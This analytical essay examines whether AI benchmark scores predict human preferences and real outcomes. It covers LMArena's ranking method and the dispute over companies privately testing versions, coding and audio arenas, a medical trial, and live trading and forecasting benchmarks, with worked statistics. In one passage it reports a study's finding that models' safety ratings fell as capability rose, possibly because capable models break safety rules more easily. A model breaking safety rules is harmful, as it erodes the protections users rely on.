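A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and B wins 60% against C. The formula multiplies these odds, so A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. On LMArena's Elo-like scale, A would be about 70 points ahead of B and 140 ahead of C.

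*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions on which the method depends. The votes must be an unbiased sample of each model's performance. Preferences must be transitive, so that if model A beats B and B beats C, A also tends to beat C. And a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other.

LMArena opened in 2023, when researchers relied heavily on multiple-choice exams that differed greatly from what people asked chatbots. Its users bring new questions every day, so developers can't memorise the answers. Singh and colleagues say that by 2025 it was the standard way to compare generative models and greatly influenced the press, the industry and academic research. Makers of new benchmarks began to cite their benchmarks' correlation with LMArena as evidence of quality.

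### Early comparisons

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several benchmarks with the English-language ratings on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. It used nine models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B.

| Benchmark | Questions and scoring | Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Average of six static tests | −0.15 |
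| GPQA | 448 graduate-level science questions | 0.37 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 0.56 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | General instructions, AI judge | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations, AI judge | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult requests from Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 0.86 |
| Auto-Arena | Debates between models, panel of AI judges | 0.92 |

The tests with open-ended requests and AI judges matched users' votes better than the exams did, probably because their requests resemble those that users make on Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard's questions come from there. AI judges may also favor some of the same kinds of answers as the voters.

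The figures are rough, though. With nine models, MMLU's 0.56 has a 95% interval from about −0.22 to 0.91, which includes the 0.85 that Spangher and colleagues found for MMLU with a different set of models. Some rows probably cover fewer than nine models. The unrounded figure for MT-Bench is 0.829, which is possible with six models but not with nine, assuming no ties. The figures for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are consistent with seven models. Zhao and colleagues also picked their models from the top 30 on Chatbot Arena, which narrows the range of models and tends to lower every correlation in the table.

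### The dispute over LMArena

A low correlation with LMArena could be due to flaws in LMArena's rankings. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, studied two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Their main complaint is that LMArena let companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model, see how each one scored, and publish only the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

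Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap is within the normal margin of error. That is correct, but it also means luck alone can move a model past four others. The copies' scores had standard errors of about 11 points. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average.

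It is less clear how much companies gained in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive after release. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size if the standard error is about 5 points.

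Companies can also gain by choosing between versions that differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. LMArena considers this a good use of testing because it helps companies find their best model. But the best model for LMArena's voters may not be the best for the insurer. The software developer Simon Willison also criticised LMArena's first reply, which stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He pointed out that a company can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score.

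Companies can also train for the LMArena leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard is a static test with an AI judge and doesn't measure real votes. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but Arena-Hard's questions come from LMArena's users, so similar training could plausibly raise a model's LMArena rating without raising its exam scores. That would lower the correlation between the two, even if the exam were as good as before.

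Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received about 30%. They also found that LMArena had in effect retired 205 models but officially listed only 47. Retired models get no new votes, which weakens the chains of comparisons that the Bradley–Terry method needs. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that it will call a released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes come in if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel.

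These problems matter more when the models being compared have similar ratings. Suppose they add random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points to the ratings. A correlation of 0.9 would fall only to 0.87 among models whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 80 points, but to 0.54 among leading models whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points. The problems therefore have relatively little effect on a benchmark's correlation with LMArena across many generations of models, but they can greatly weaken its correlation among the current leaders.

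### Does everyone prefer the same models?

Even a perfect average ranking might not suit a particular user. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed separate rankings for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The mean Spearman correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo ratings, which change after every vote, and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry ratings. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking fails to capture most individuals' preferences.

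The data can't support such a strong conclusion. These users asked an average of 59 questions each, spread over 20 models, so each model appeared in about six of a typical user's votes. Suppose everyone had the same tastes and the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points. By a rough calculation, chance alone would reduce the expected correlation to about 0.6 for a user with 59 votes and 0.4 for a user with 25. The observed 0.43 is therefore compatible with small differences in taste. The 0.04 comes from the same votes, so the gap between the two figures must come from the rating method, not the users. People surely differ in taste, but measuring how much would take far more votes per person.

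### Copilot Arena: votes from programmers at work

LMArena's users have no particular job to finish, whereas *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers while they worked. Its free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code showed two suggested pieces of code. Programmers pressed Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and each acceptance counted as a vote. A programmer who liked neither kept typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, and DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest.

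Chi and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with three static coding benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench) and with LMArena's general and coding rankings. Each static benchmark had results for at least eight of the ten models. The intervals below use the earlier formula for Spearman correlations and show the effect of having eight or ten models.

| Ranking compared with Copilot Arena | Spearman correlation | 95% interval with 8 models | 95% interval with 10 models |
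|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark with the highest correlation | 0.10 | −0.65 to 0.75 | −0.57 to 0.69 |
| Static benchmark with the middle correlation | −0.10 | −0.75 to 0.65 | −0.69 to 0.57 |
| Static benchmark with the lowest correlation | −0.15 | −0.77 to 0.62 | −0.71 to 0.53 |
| LMArena, general | 0.48 | −0.38 to 0.90 | −0.25 to 0.86 |
| LMArena, coding | 0.62 | −0.23 to 0.93 | −0.08 to 0.91 |

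Chi and colleagues infer that human votes probably capture something that static benchmarks miss. The correlations support this but don't establish it. All five intervals include zero, and they overlap heavily. If the correlations were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.62 and −0.15 about 12% of the time with ten models and 19% with eight. These percentages are only rough, because the correlations all involve the same models and the same Copilot Arena ranking. The three low correlations also aren't separate pieces of evidence, since one model with an unusual rank on Copilot Arena could lower all of them.

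Noise in the votes is probably not the main reason for the low correlations. The models' estimated strengths range from 0.07 to −0.15, with margins of error of about 0.03, which implies a reliability of around 0.95. Five models in the middle are too close to separate, but shuffling them at random would still give an average correlation of 0.88 with the original ranking. These figures are somewhat too optimistic because the calculations assume that votes are independent, although each user cast about seven.

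Users accepted the top suggestion in 86% of votes. Chi and colleagues randomised the order, so this didn't favour any model, but it made the models look more alike. The best of the ten should beat the worst in only 55% of votes, based on their estimated strengths.

The disagreement more likely arose because the programmers' work differed from the tests. Algorithm design problems, which are common in coding benchmarks, made up only 18% of that work. Chi and colleagues compared the models' win rates on those problems with their win rates on building websites and the systems behind them. Of 90 possible changes in win rate, 28 were larger than about 17 percentage points. When they compared Python with other programming languages, only 6 were that large. Testing only Python may therefore be less of a problem than testing only algorithm design. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini tended to rank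 higher on the static benchmarks than with Copilot Arena's users.

The programmers also often needed code to fit between existing lines, which many chat models weren't trained to write. Chi and colleagues therefore asked the models to repeat some of the surrounding code, then deleted the overlap. On a separate test of filling gaps, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56% to 73% and GPT-4o mini's from 10% to 43%. Copilot Arena ranks the models as they perform with this workaround, so a company that builds its own coding tool could get a different ranking.

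### BigCodeArena: voting after running the code

Long programs are hard to judge by reading. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a site that runs both models' programs so users can play a game or click through a web page before voting. They kept 4,731 votes on ten models from conversations in which the user made at least two requests and ran the code.

The Spearman correlation with LMArena's coding ranking was 0.68. It was 0.50 with WebDev Arena, where people vote on websites, and 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a static benchmark that Zhuo also led. If all ten models appeared in both rankings being compared, the confidence interval is about 0.01 to 0.93 for the 0.68 and −0.30 to 0.84 for the 0.43. As with Copilot Arena, rankings based on other votes correlated better than the static benchmark did, but the gap is much smaller. BigCodeBench was also one of the three static benchmarks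 compared with Copilot Arena, none of which had a correlation above 0.10. Different models, different tasks or chance could each explain its higher correlation here.

Zhuo and colleagues also checked the quality of the votes, which few such studies do. Two experienced programmers judged 470 of the conversations without seeing the users' votes. They agreed with the users 80% and 86% of the time, and with each other 83% of the time. Because the programmers agreed with the users about as often as with each other, careless voting is unlikely to explain the modest correlation with BigCodeBench.

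### Voice assistants

Large audio models accept speech directly, without a separate program to transcribe it. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) paid 484 people to speak to such systems and choose between written replies. The participants cast 7,500 votes on six systems, 500 for each pair. None of the 20 static speech tests in the comparison had a Spearman correlation above 0.49 or a Kendall correlation above 0.33 with users' preferences.

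The study has many votes but only six systems. A Spearman correlation of 0.49 from six systems has an interval from about −0.58 to 0.94. That correlation is also the highest of 20, and the highest of several results usually overstates the true relationship. Li and colleagues found that five underlying dimensions account for 95% of the variation in the static scores. If the tests are treated as five unrelated random rankings of six systems, the highest correlation would average about 0.5 by chance. The study therefore gives no good evidence that any single test predicts users' preferences, though it can't rule out that some do.

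One regression used differences in test scores to predict individual votes. The test with the strongest positive link to users' preferences, with a coefficient of 0.314, was guessing a speaker's age. Every model scored below 14.3% on it, the level expected from random guessing, so a better score can hardly reflect a useful ability to judge age. Li and colleagues suspect that it reflects systematic biases in the models. With only six systems, almost any quirk that the popular ones happen to share can look predictive.

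The correlations may be weak simply because many of the tests measure whether a model can recognise accents, emotions or sarcasm from a voice, while half the users in a sample of 100 recordings just asked for information, such as what a galaxy is. The most popular system was a pipeline that transcribed the speech with one program and passed the text to Llama 3 8B, a small language model. On every type of speech test, at least one model that processed the audio directly did better than this pipeline. Users most often explained their votes by the amount of detail in the reply (31% of explanations), then by helpfulness (24%), and only 11% mentioned accuracy.

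A follow-up study, *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), found much better agreement. It had people hold ten-minute spoken conversations with one of seven models and rate them. The 776 ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the models' average scores on 40 static tasks. The interval, about 0.27 to 0.98, is wide but excludes zero. The 0.85 is for an average over tasks chosen for their relevance to conversation, such as following instructions and using tools, whereas the earlier study's 0.49 was for its best single test. The studies also used different models and different kinds of correlation, so they don't contradict each other.

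Gan and colleagues then weighted the test questions to predict the ratings and reached a correlation of 0.98. Seven models are very few for choosing weights, so the weights still need to be tested on new models. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to text and reports that the reweighted benchmarks accurately ranked models left out of the fitting, including much larger ones. This suggests that an existing benchmark may contain information about preferences that is lost in a plain average.

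### Why one study found strong agreement

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, found that most benchmarks correlated strongly with people's ratings, a far more optimistic result than those of the coding and audio studies. They compared 160 standard benchmarks and parts of benchmarks, including MMLU, with human judgements of 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. For each request or conversation, at least three of 2,104 paid annotators compared the model's response with one from GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. The result held for Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations.

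But each of those correlations uses only four models, the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. With four models, even a Pearson correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to nearly 1. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a benchmark that ranked them at random would match the human order perfectly about 4% of the time. Among 160 such benchmarks, we would expect six or seven perfect matches.

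The four models also share a developer, training data and training methods, and differ mainly in size. Larger models usually do better on exams and write better replies, so the two sets of scores rise together. In the coding and audio studies, the models came from different companies and differed in style, training and purpose as well as size. Schaeffer and colleagues' result therefore helps a developer predict whether a bigger version of the same model will please users more, but it is of little help to an insurer choosing between models from different companies.

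Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three dimensions accounted for the whole table of correlations, which they take as a sign of a few underlying kinds of performance. But with four models, such an analysis can never find more than three dimensions, because each set of scores has only three independent differences between models. They also used the benchmarks to predict each model's ratings from the other three, with good results, but warn that so few models may not represent others.

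Ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to elicit harmful or dishonest answers fell as most benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor. Ratings for help with language, which included rewording a sentence to make it friendlier, had no clear relation to most benchmarks. That category is closer than most to the insurer's letters. So even within one family of models, benchmarks can correlate strongly with ratings on average but weakly with ratings for the task a user cares about.

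### What people achieve with a model

People can prefer a model that doesn't help them. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured how well people did on a task instead of which model they preferred. They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

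Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The models had most of the necessary knowledge, but it was lost in their conversations with participants. Performance on exam-style medical questions and in conversations with AI-simulated patients did not predict this failure.

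The trial shows that a model's exam score can be a very poor estimate of what people achieve with its help, but three models are too few to show whether a better score leads to better results for users. If the insurer's staff have to explain each claim to the model and decide which parts of its draft to keep, a test that gives the model all the facts at once leaves out much of the job.

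## Do benchmark scores predict results in live markets and forecasting?

Besides answering letters, an insurer invests its customers' premiums and estimates events such as next winter's storm losses. A model that helps with either job is scored on what happens afterwards, so its score depends partly on luck but not on anyone's taste. Researchers have found almost no correlation between models' general ratings and their profits from trading shares, and a moderate one between general ability and forecast accuracy. Part of that difference is probably due to how much luck affects the results of each test.

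### LiveTradeBench

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with trading. In it, 21 language models managed two simulated portfolios at real prices for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. One could hold shares in 15 large US companies, such as Apple, Walmart and Exxon Mobil. The other could hold ten contracts on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. A contract such as "US recession in 2025?" has a Yes price and a No price, and a Yes price of 5 cents implies a probability of about 5%.

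Every model received recent prices, news summaries and a record of its portfolio, then output the percentage to hold in each asset and in cash. The models paid no trading fees and could not bet on a share price falling.

Yu and colleagues report several measures of success, including cumulative return, which is the gain or loss over the whole period as a share of the starting money. GPT-4.1's share portfolio started with $1,000 and returned 6.25%, so it ended with about $1,062. The Sharpe ratio adjusts for risk by subtracting the return on a very safe investment from the portfolio's average return, then dividing by the volatility (the standard deviation of the returns). A portfolio that beats the safe investment by 10 percentage points a year with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

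All 21 models made money on shares, with returns from 1.78% to 6.25%. On Polymarket, 17 of them lost money, and returns ranged from −57.6% to 20.5%.

| Comparison across 21 models | Spearman correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena score and return on shares | 0.054 | −0.39 to 0.47 |
| LMArena score and return on Polymarket | −0.38 | −0.71 to 0.08 |
| Sharpe ratios in the two markets | 0.06 | −0.38 to 0.48 |

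The paper reports the first two correlations but describes the third only as close to zero. The 0.06 is a new calculation from the paper's table of results, and the corresponding Pearson correlation is −0.02. The intervals are also newly calculated, with the earlier formula for Spearman correlations.

The paper's two LMArena correlations use cumulative returns, but the accompanying figure plots Sharpe ratios, and there is no Pearson correlation for either. For shares, the choice of measure hardly matters, because the two rank the models almost identically (ρ = 0.99). On Polymarket they agree less well (ρ = 0.87). DeepSeek-R1 lost 13% there but has a slightly positive Sharpe ratio, which is possible because the ratio uses the average daily return. A portfolio that falls 50% one day and rises 60% the next has an average daily return of 5% but has lost 20% of its value.

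Yu and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between static evaluation and real-world competence. LMArena's ratings come from live votes, though, so the study compares one live evaluation with two others. The models people liked best were not the best traders over these 50 days, but the study doesn't test whether exam scores predict trading results.

### How much of the ranking was luck?

The intervals in the table account for the small number of models, but 50 days of trading is also a small sample of each model's skill. With 252 trading days in a year, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over 50 days is roughly √(252/50), or 2.2. The models' ratios on shares ranged from 0.60 to 2.64. A model in the middle, with a ratio of about 1.4, would have a 95% interval from about −3.0 to 5.8. The paper does not include this calculation or the others in this subsection.

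Comparisons between models are more precise than that, because all the models chose from the same 15 shares and most of them gained when the market rose. If c is the average correlation between two models' daily returns, the Sharpe ratios of equally skilled models would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 × √(1 − c). The actual standard deviation was 0.63. Luck alone would produce that much variation if c were about 0.92, which is plausible for portfolios built from the same large companies. If c were 0.98, luck would account for only about a quarter of the variance, and the reliability of the ranking would be about 0.75. The published results don't include c, so the reliability could be anywhere from zero to fairly high.

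This makes the correlation of 0.054 very weak evidence. If the true correlation between LMArena scores and trading skill were 0.8, and the ranking by returns had a reliability of 0.2, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.36, which is inside the interval from −0.39 to 0.47.

The Polymarket result is somewhat better evidence against a strong positive relationship, because the upper end of its interval is 0.08. But the interval is too narrow, because the 21 models come from only eight developers, and models from the same developer may trade alike. The results also depend on ten contracts. On 13 October, most agents switched from No to Yes on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine after two optimistic news stories, and gained nothing because the price barely moved. Four days later, most increased their Yes positions when Ukraine's president visited the White House, and the price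 rose. Because most agents made the same trades, a different turn in this one negotiation could have changed the results of many models at once.

Models with more volatile Polymarket portfolios also tended to lose more money, with a Spearman correlation of −0.65 between volatility and return. It isn't certain which caused which, because a large loss itself raises volatility. But when most bets lose, a cautious model will look skilful, and it could rank near the bottom in a month when most bets win. If the models with high LMArena scores just took more risk, that could explain the −0.38 correlation.

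Yu and colleagues infer from the lack of agreement between the two markets' rankings that each market needs its own strategy, but two rankings that are mostly luck would also disagree. Their claim that reasoning models have no trading advantage rests on even less data. DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" version of Qwen3 did badly on shares, but OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, had the second-highest return of all 21.

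### Were the agents guessing?

Yu and colleagues checked whether the agents traded at random. They recalculated the returns as if each agent had held the portfolio it chose several days earlier. If the agent's choices were unrelated to current events, the delay should make no systematic difference. On Polymarket, delays lowered the average return by about 2%. The effect on shares was small, and a two-day delay raised the return by 0.03%.

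The paper's formula is flawed because it also shortens the period as the delay grows. With a delay of 16 days, it leaves out 16 days at each end and covers only 18 of the 50. Since every model made money on shares, leaving out days could lower the return even if the delay did no harm. That explanation fits Polymarket less well, because most models lost money there.

The Polymarket result is therefore reasonable evidence that the agents used current information. It doesn't show that some agents used it better than others, since 21 equally skilled agents would pass the same test. Researchers could check for stable differences by comparing the agents' rankings in odd and even weeks.

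They would also need to run each model more than once. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that language models make drastically different trades from one run to the next, even with settings meant to make their output repeatable, and describes single live runs as statistically unreliable. LiveTradeBench has only one result per model in each market, and a second GPT-4.1 agent trading at the same time might have had a quite different result.

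### Agent Market Arena: does the model matter?

A trading agent consists of a language model and a framework, the program that gives the model information, divides up the work and turns its answers into trades. In LiveTradeBench, every model used the same framework. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) varied both. Its Agent Market Arena combined four frameworks with five models and had each pair decide once a day whether to buy, sell or hold Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. The published results cover August and September 2025.

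The simplest framework, InvestorAgent, is a single agent with a memory of past trades. In TradeAgent, several agents act as analysts and debate before another agent proposes a trade. HedgeFundAgent has 16 specialised agents, some modelled on famous investors, that report to two managers. Qian and colleagues conclude that the framework influenced profits more than the model did.

For Tesla, average returns calculated from their table support this. They range from −29% to 25% across frameworks, but only from about −10% to 3% across models. However, HedgeFundAgent's results are identical to two decimal places under all five models, on all four assets. Either the choice of model never affected its decisions, or there is an error in the experiment or the table. In both cases, HedgeFundAgent's results make the choice of model look less important than it is in the other three frameworks.

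Changing the model inside a framework could make a large difference:

| Framework | Lowest return on Tesla | Highest return on Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | 10.57% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 40.83% (GPT-4.1) |
| TradeAgent | −38.72% (GPT-4.1) | 21.91% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| DeepFundAgent | −15.43% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 13.89% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4.1 was the best model in one framework and the worst in another. If that pattern is real, no benchmark that gives each model a single score could predict trading results across frameworks, because the models' ranking would depend on the framework. But the pattern may be luck, since price movements alone give the two-month return from holding Tesla shares a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Holding the shares would have earned 46.88%, more than any agent made trading them, although Qian and colleagues say that agents can consistently outperform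 this strategy.

### Later trading tests

Other live tests cover more markets. *AI-Trader* (2025) tests agents on US shares, shares listed in mainland China and cryptocurrencies. It reports that most agents had poor returns and that general intelligence did not automatically bring trading skill. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, a University of Hong Kong project, has agents trade currencies using models from ten families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. If it ranks one model from each family, the Spearman correlation between that ranking and a benchmark's would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant.

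*LiveOption* (2026) has agents trade options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Typical returns were negative in every task. In trading around companies' earnings reports, only the widest gap between agents remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Without such a correction, about ten of the 210 pairs among LiveTradeBench's 21 models would differ "significantly" at the usual 5% level even if all the models were equally good.

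In *LiveMACE* (2026), agents trade cryptocurrencies and US shares every four hours, and their accounts never reset. All the agents share a basic framework, to which researchers add a feature such as memory or extra tools. This shows what a feature contributes more clearly than comparing four entirely different frameworks would. The researchers also examine how each agent reaches its decisions, which may reveal a weakness sooner than profits do.

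The error in a Sharpe ratio depends mainly on how long the test lasts, so making decisions more often doesn't by itself make the ratio much more precise. Fifty days of four-hourly returns leave nearly as much doubt about a portfolio's average return as 50 daily returns. If two share portfolios have a daily correlation of 0.92 and true annual Sharpe ratios that differ by 0.5, a difference of that size would take about two and a half years to become statistically significant. By then, newer models would probably have replaced the ones being compared. A test can gain precision faster by having agents make many unrelated bets, which is close to what forecasting benchmarks do.

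### Forecasting future events

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has models estimate the probabilities of events that have not yet happened. It releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Others, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, are based on regularly updated data. The answers don't exist when the models reply, so they can't have leaked.

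The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

A forecasting score averaged over 1,000 questions depends much less on luck than the return on one portfolio does. Suppose the difference between two models' Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.021 after 50 independent questions and 0.005 after 1,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best models improved by about 0.015 over a recent year, which would be detectable with 1,000 questions but not with 50. Real questions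 are not fully independent, however, because a single event such as a stock market crash would decide many of the financial ones. If 1,000 questions gave only as much information as 200 independent ones, the standard error would be about 0.011.

Forecasting accuracy is also more clearly related to general ability than trading profits are. Karger and colleagues compared 17 models' Brier scores with their LMArena ratings. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They built a second forecasting test from Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. The models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast later events, such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities.

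| Comparison | Models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena and ForecastBench | 17 | 0.68 (Pearson) | 0.30 to 0.87 |
| Epoch index and ForecastBench | 23 | 0.68 (Spearman) | 0.33 to 0.87 |
| Epoch index and Freeciv forecasts | 31 | 0.48 (Spearman) | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| ForecastBench and Freeciv forecasts | 30 | 0.43 (Spearman) | 0.07 to 0.69 |

A positive number here means agreement, even though lower Brier scores are better. All four intervals exclude zero, but they use the same formulas as before, which treat related models as independent.

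The second row is more direct evidence about static benchmarks than LiveTradeBench is, because the Epoch index draws on tests with fixed tasks. The first row is more comparable to LiveTradeBench, since both studies used LMArena. LMArena ratings correlated at 0.68 with forecasting accuracy and 0.054 with returns on shares. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

The studies also differ in the range of their models, so their results don't show that trading is a separate skill. ForecastBench's first 17 models ran from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is a much wider range of ability than in LiveTradeBench, whose models all came out between May 2024 and August 2025. The Freeciv comparison also covers a wide range, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1. An insurer choosing among the current top models, which are closer in ability, should therefore expect lower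 correlations.

Even two forecasting tests can rank models differently. Performance on the Freeciv forecasts correlated with performance on ForecastBench at 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead, but only 0.17 for events 150 turns ahead. Distant events in the game may depend more on chance or require a different kind of reasoning.

Other live forecasting tests measure different things. FutureX adds new questions daily, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that it scores answers only as right or wrong. A model that is 51% sure gets the same credit as one that is 99% sure, so the score doesn't measure whether its probabilities are sensible. Prophet Arena, described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), also rates how well models use sources and evidence when they forecast. GPT-5 averaged 3.88 out of 5 and Llama 4 Scout 2.68, as one would expect from their general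 ability. Trading shares on LiveTradeBench, Llama 4 Scout earned 4.65%, only slightly less than GPT-5's 5.31%.

### Accuracy is not the same as profit

A forecaster can be accurate without being able to make money. If a contract on a recession costs 5 cents and a model puts the probability at 5%, the forecast will get an excellent Brier score if there is no recession. But trading on it has no expected profit, because the price already matches the forecast. To make a profit other than by luck or by taking on risk, a trader has to know something the price doesn't reflect. If other traders already have the same knowledge, greater general ability could therefore improve a model's forecasts a great deal but hardly increase its profits.

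Results on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions suggest that the market price is hard to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the market price they were given, and none had beaten it once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Two came close: a system from Cassi AI and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

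On market questions, a model can get a good score by copying the market price. A correlation between benchmark results and accuracy on these questions may therefore partly reflect which models copy the price. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions based on data when they compared ForecastBench with the Freeciv forecasts.

### The latest standings

In 2024, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than any model on ForecastBench. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions based on data, 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard.

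The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions they never saw, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

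The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a negligible gap (p = 0.94). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot in summer 2026.

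Many of the leading entries are systems built around language models. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model check the reasoning. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems. An insurer that picked its forecaster from a ranking of general models could therefore miss the best system available, even if the ranking ordered those models correctly.

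## Why do static benchmarks agree so strongly with one another?

The Epoch Capabilities Index can combine dozens of benchmarks into one score because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. This agreement could help the insurer, since a model that leads in mathematics, coding and science might well lead on letters too. But benchmarks can also agree simply because a comparison includes models of very different sizes and ages, and that kind of agreement is little help in choosing among models released this month.

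### Epoch AI's correlation table

Epoch AI computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a set where each pair shared at least five models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The method notes reverse the last two figures, but the main text and an Epoch AI newsletter both give the higher figure for pairs in the same category. The set has 17 benchmarks according to the main text, but 15 according to the notes and the newsletter.

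These benchmarks only narrowly meet Campbell and Fiske's condition that tests of different concepts should correlate less than tests of the same concept. In normally distributed data, two tests with a Spearman correlation of 0.79 order about 80% of model pairs the same way, and two with a correlation of 0.68 order about 75% the same way. A mathematics benchmark therefore ranks models in almost the same order as a coding benchmark.

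Epoch AI correlates ranks, which allows for curved relationships between benchmarks, but correlations based on few models are still imprecise. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about −0.56 to 0.99, so the median correlation is more trustworthy than any single entry in the table.

Epoch AI also warns that the range of models' release dates affects the correlations. One benchmark in its collection, METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other benchmarks.

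### The general factor

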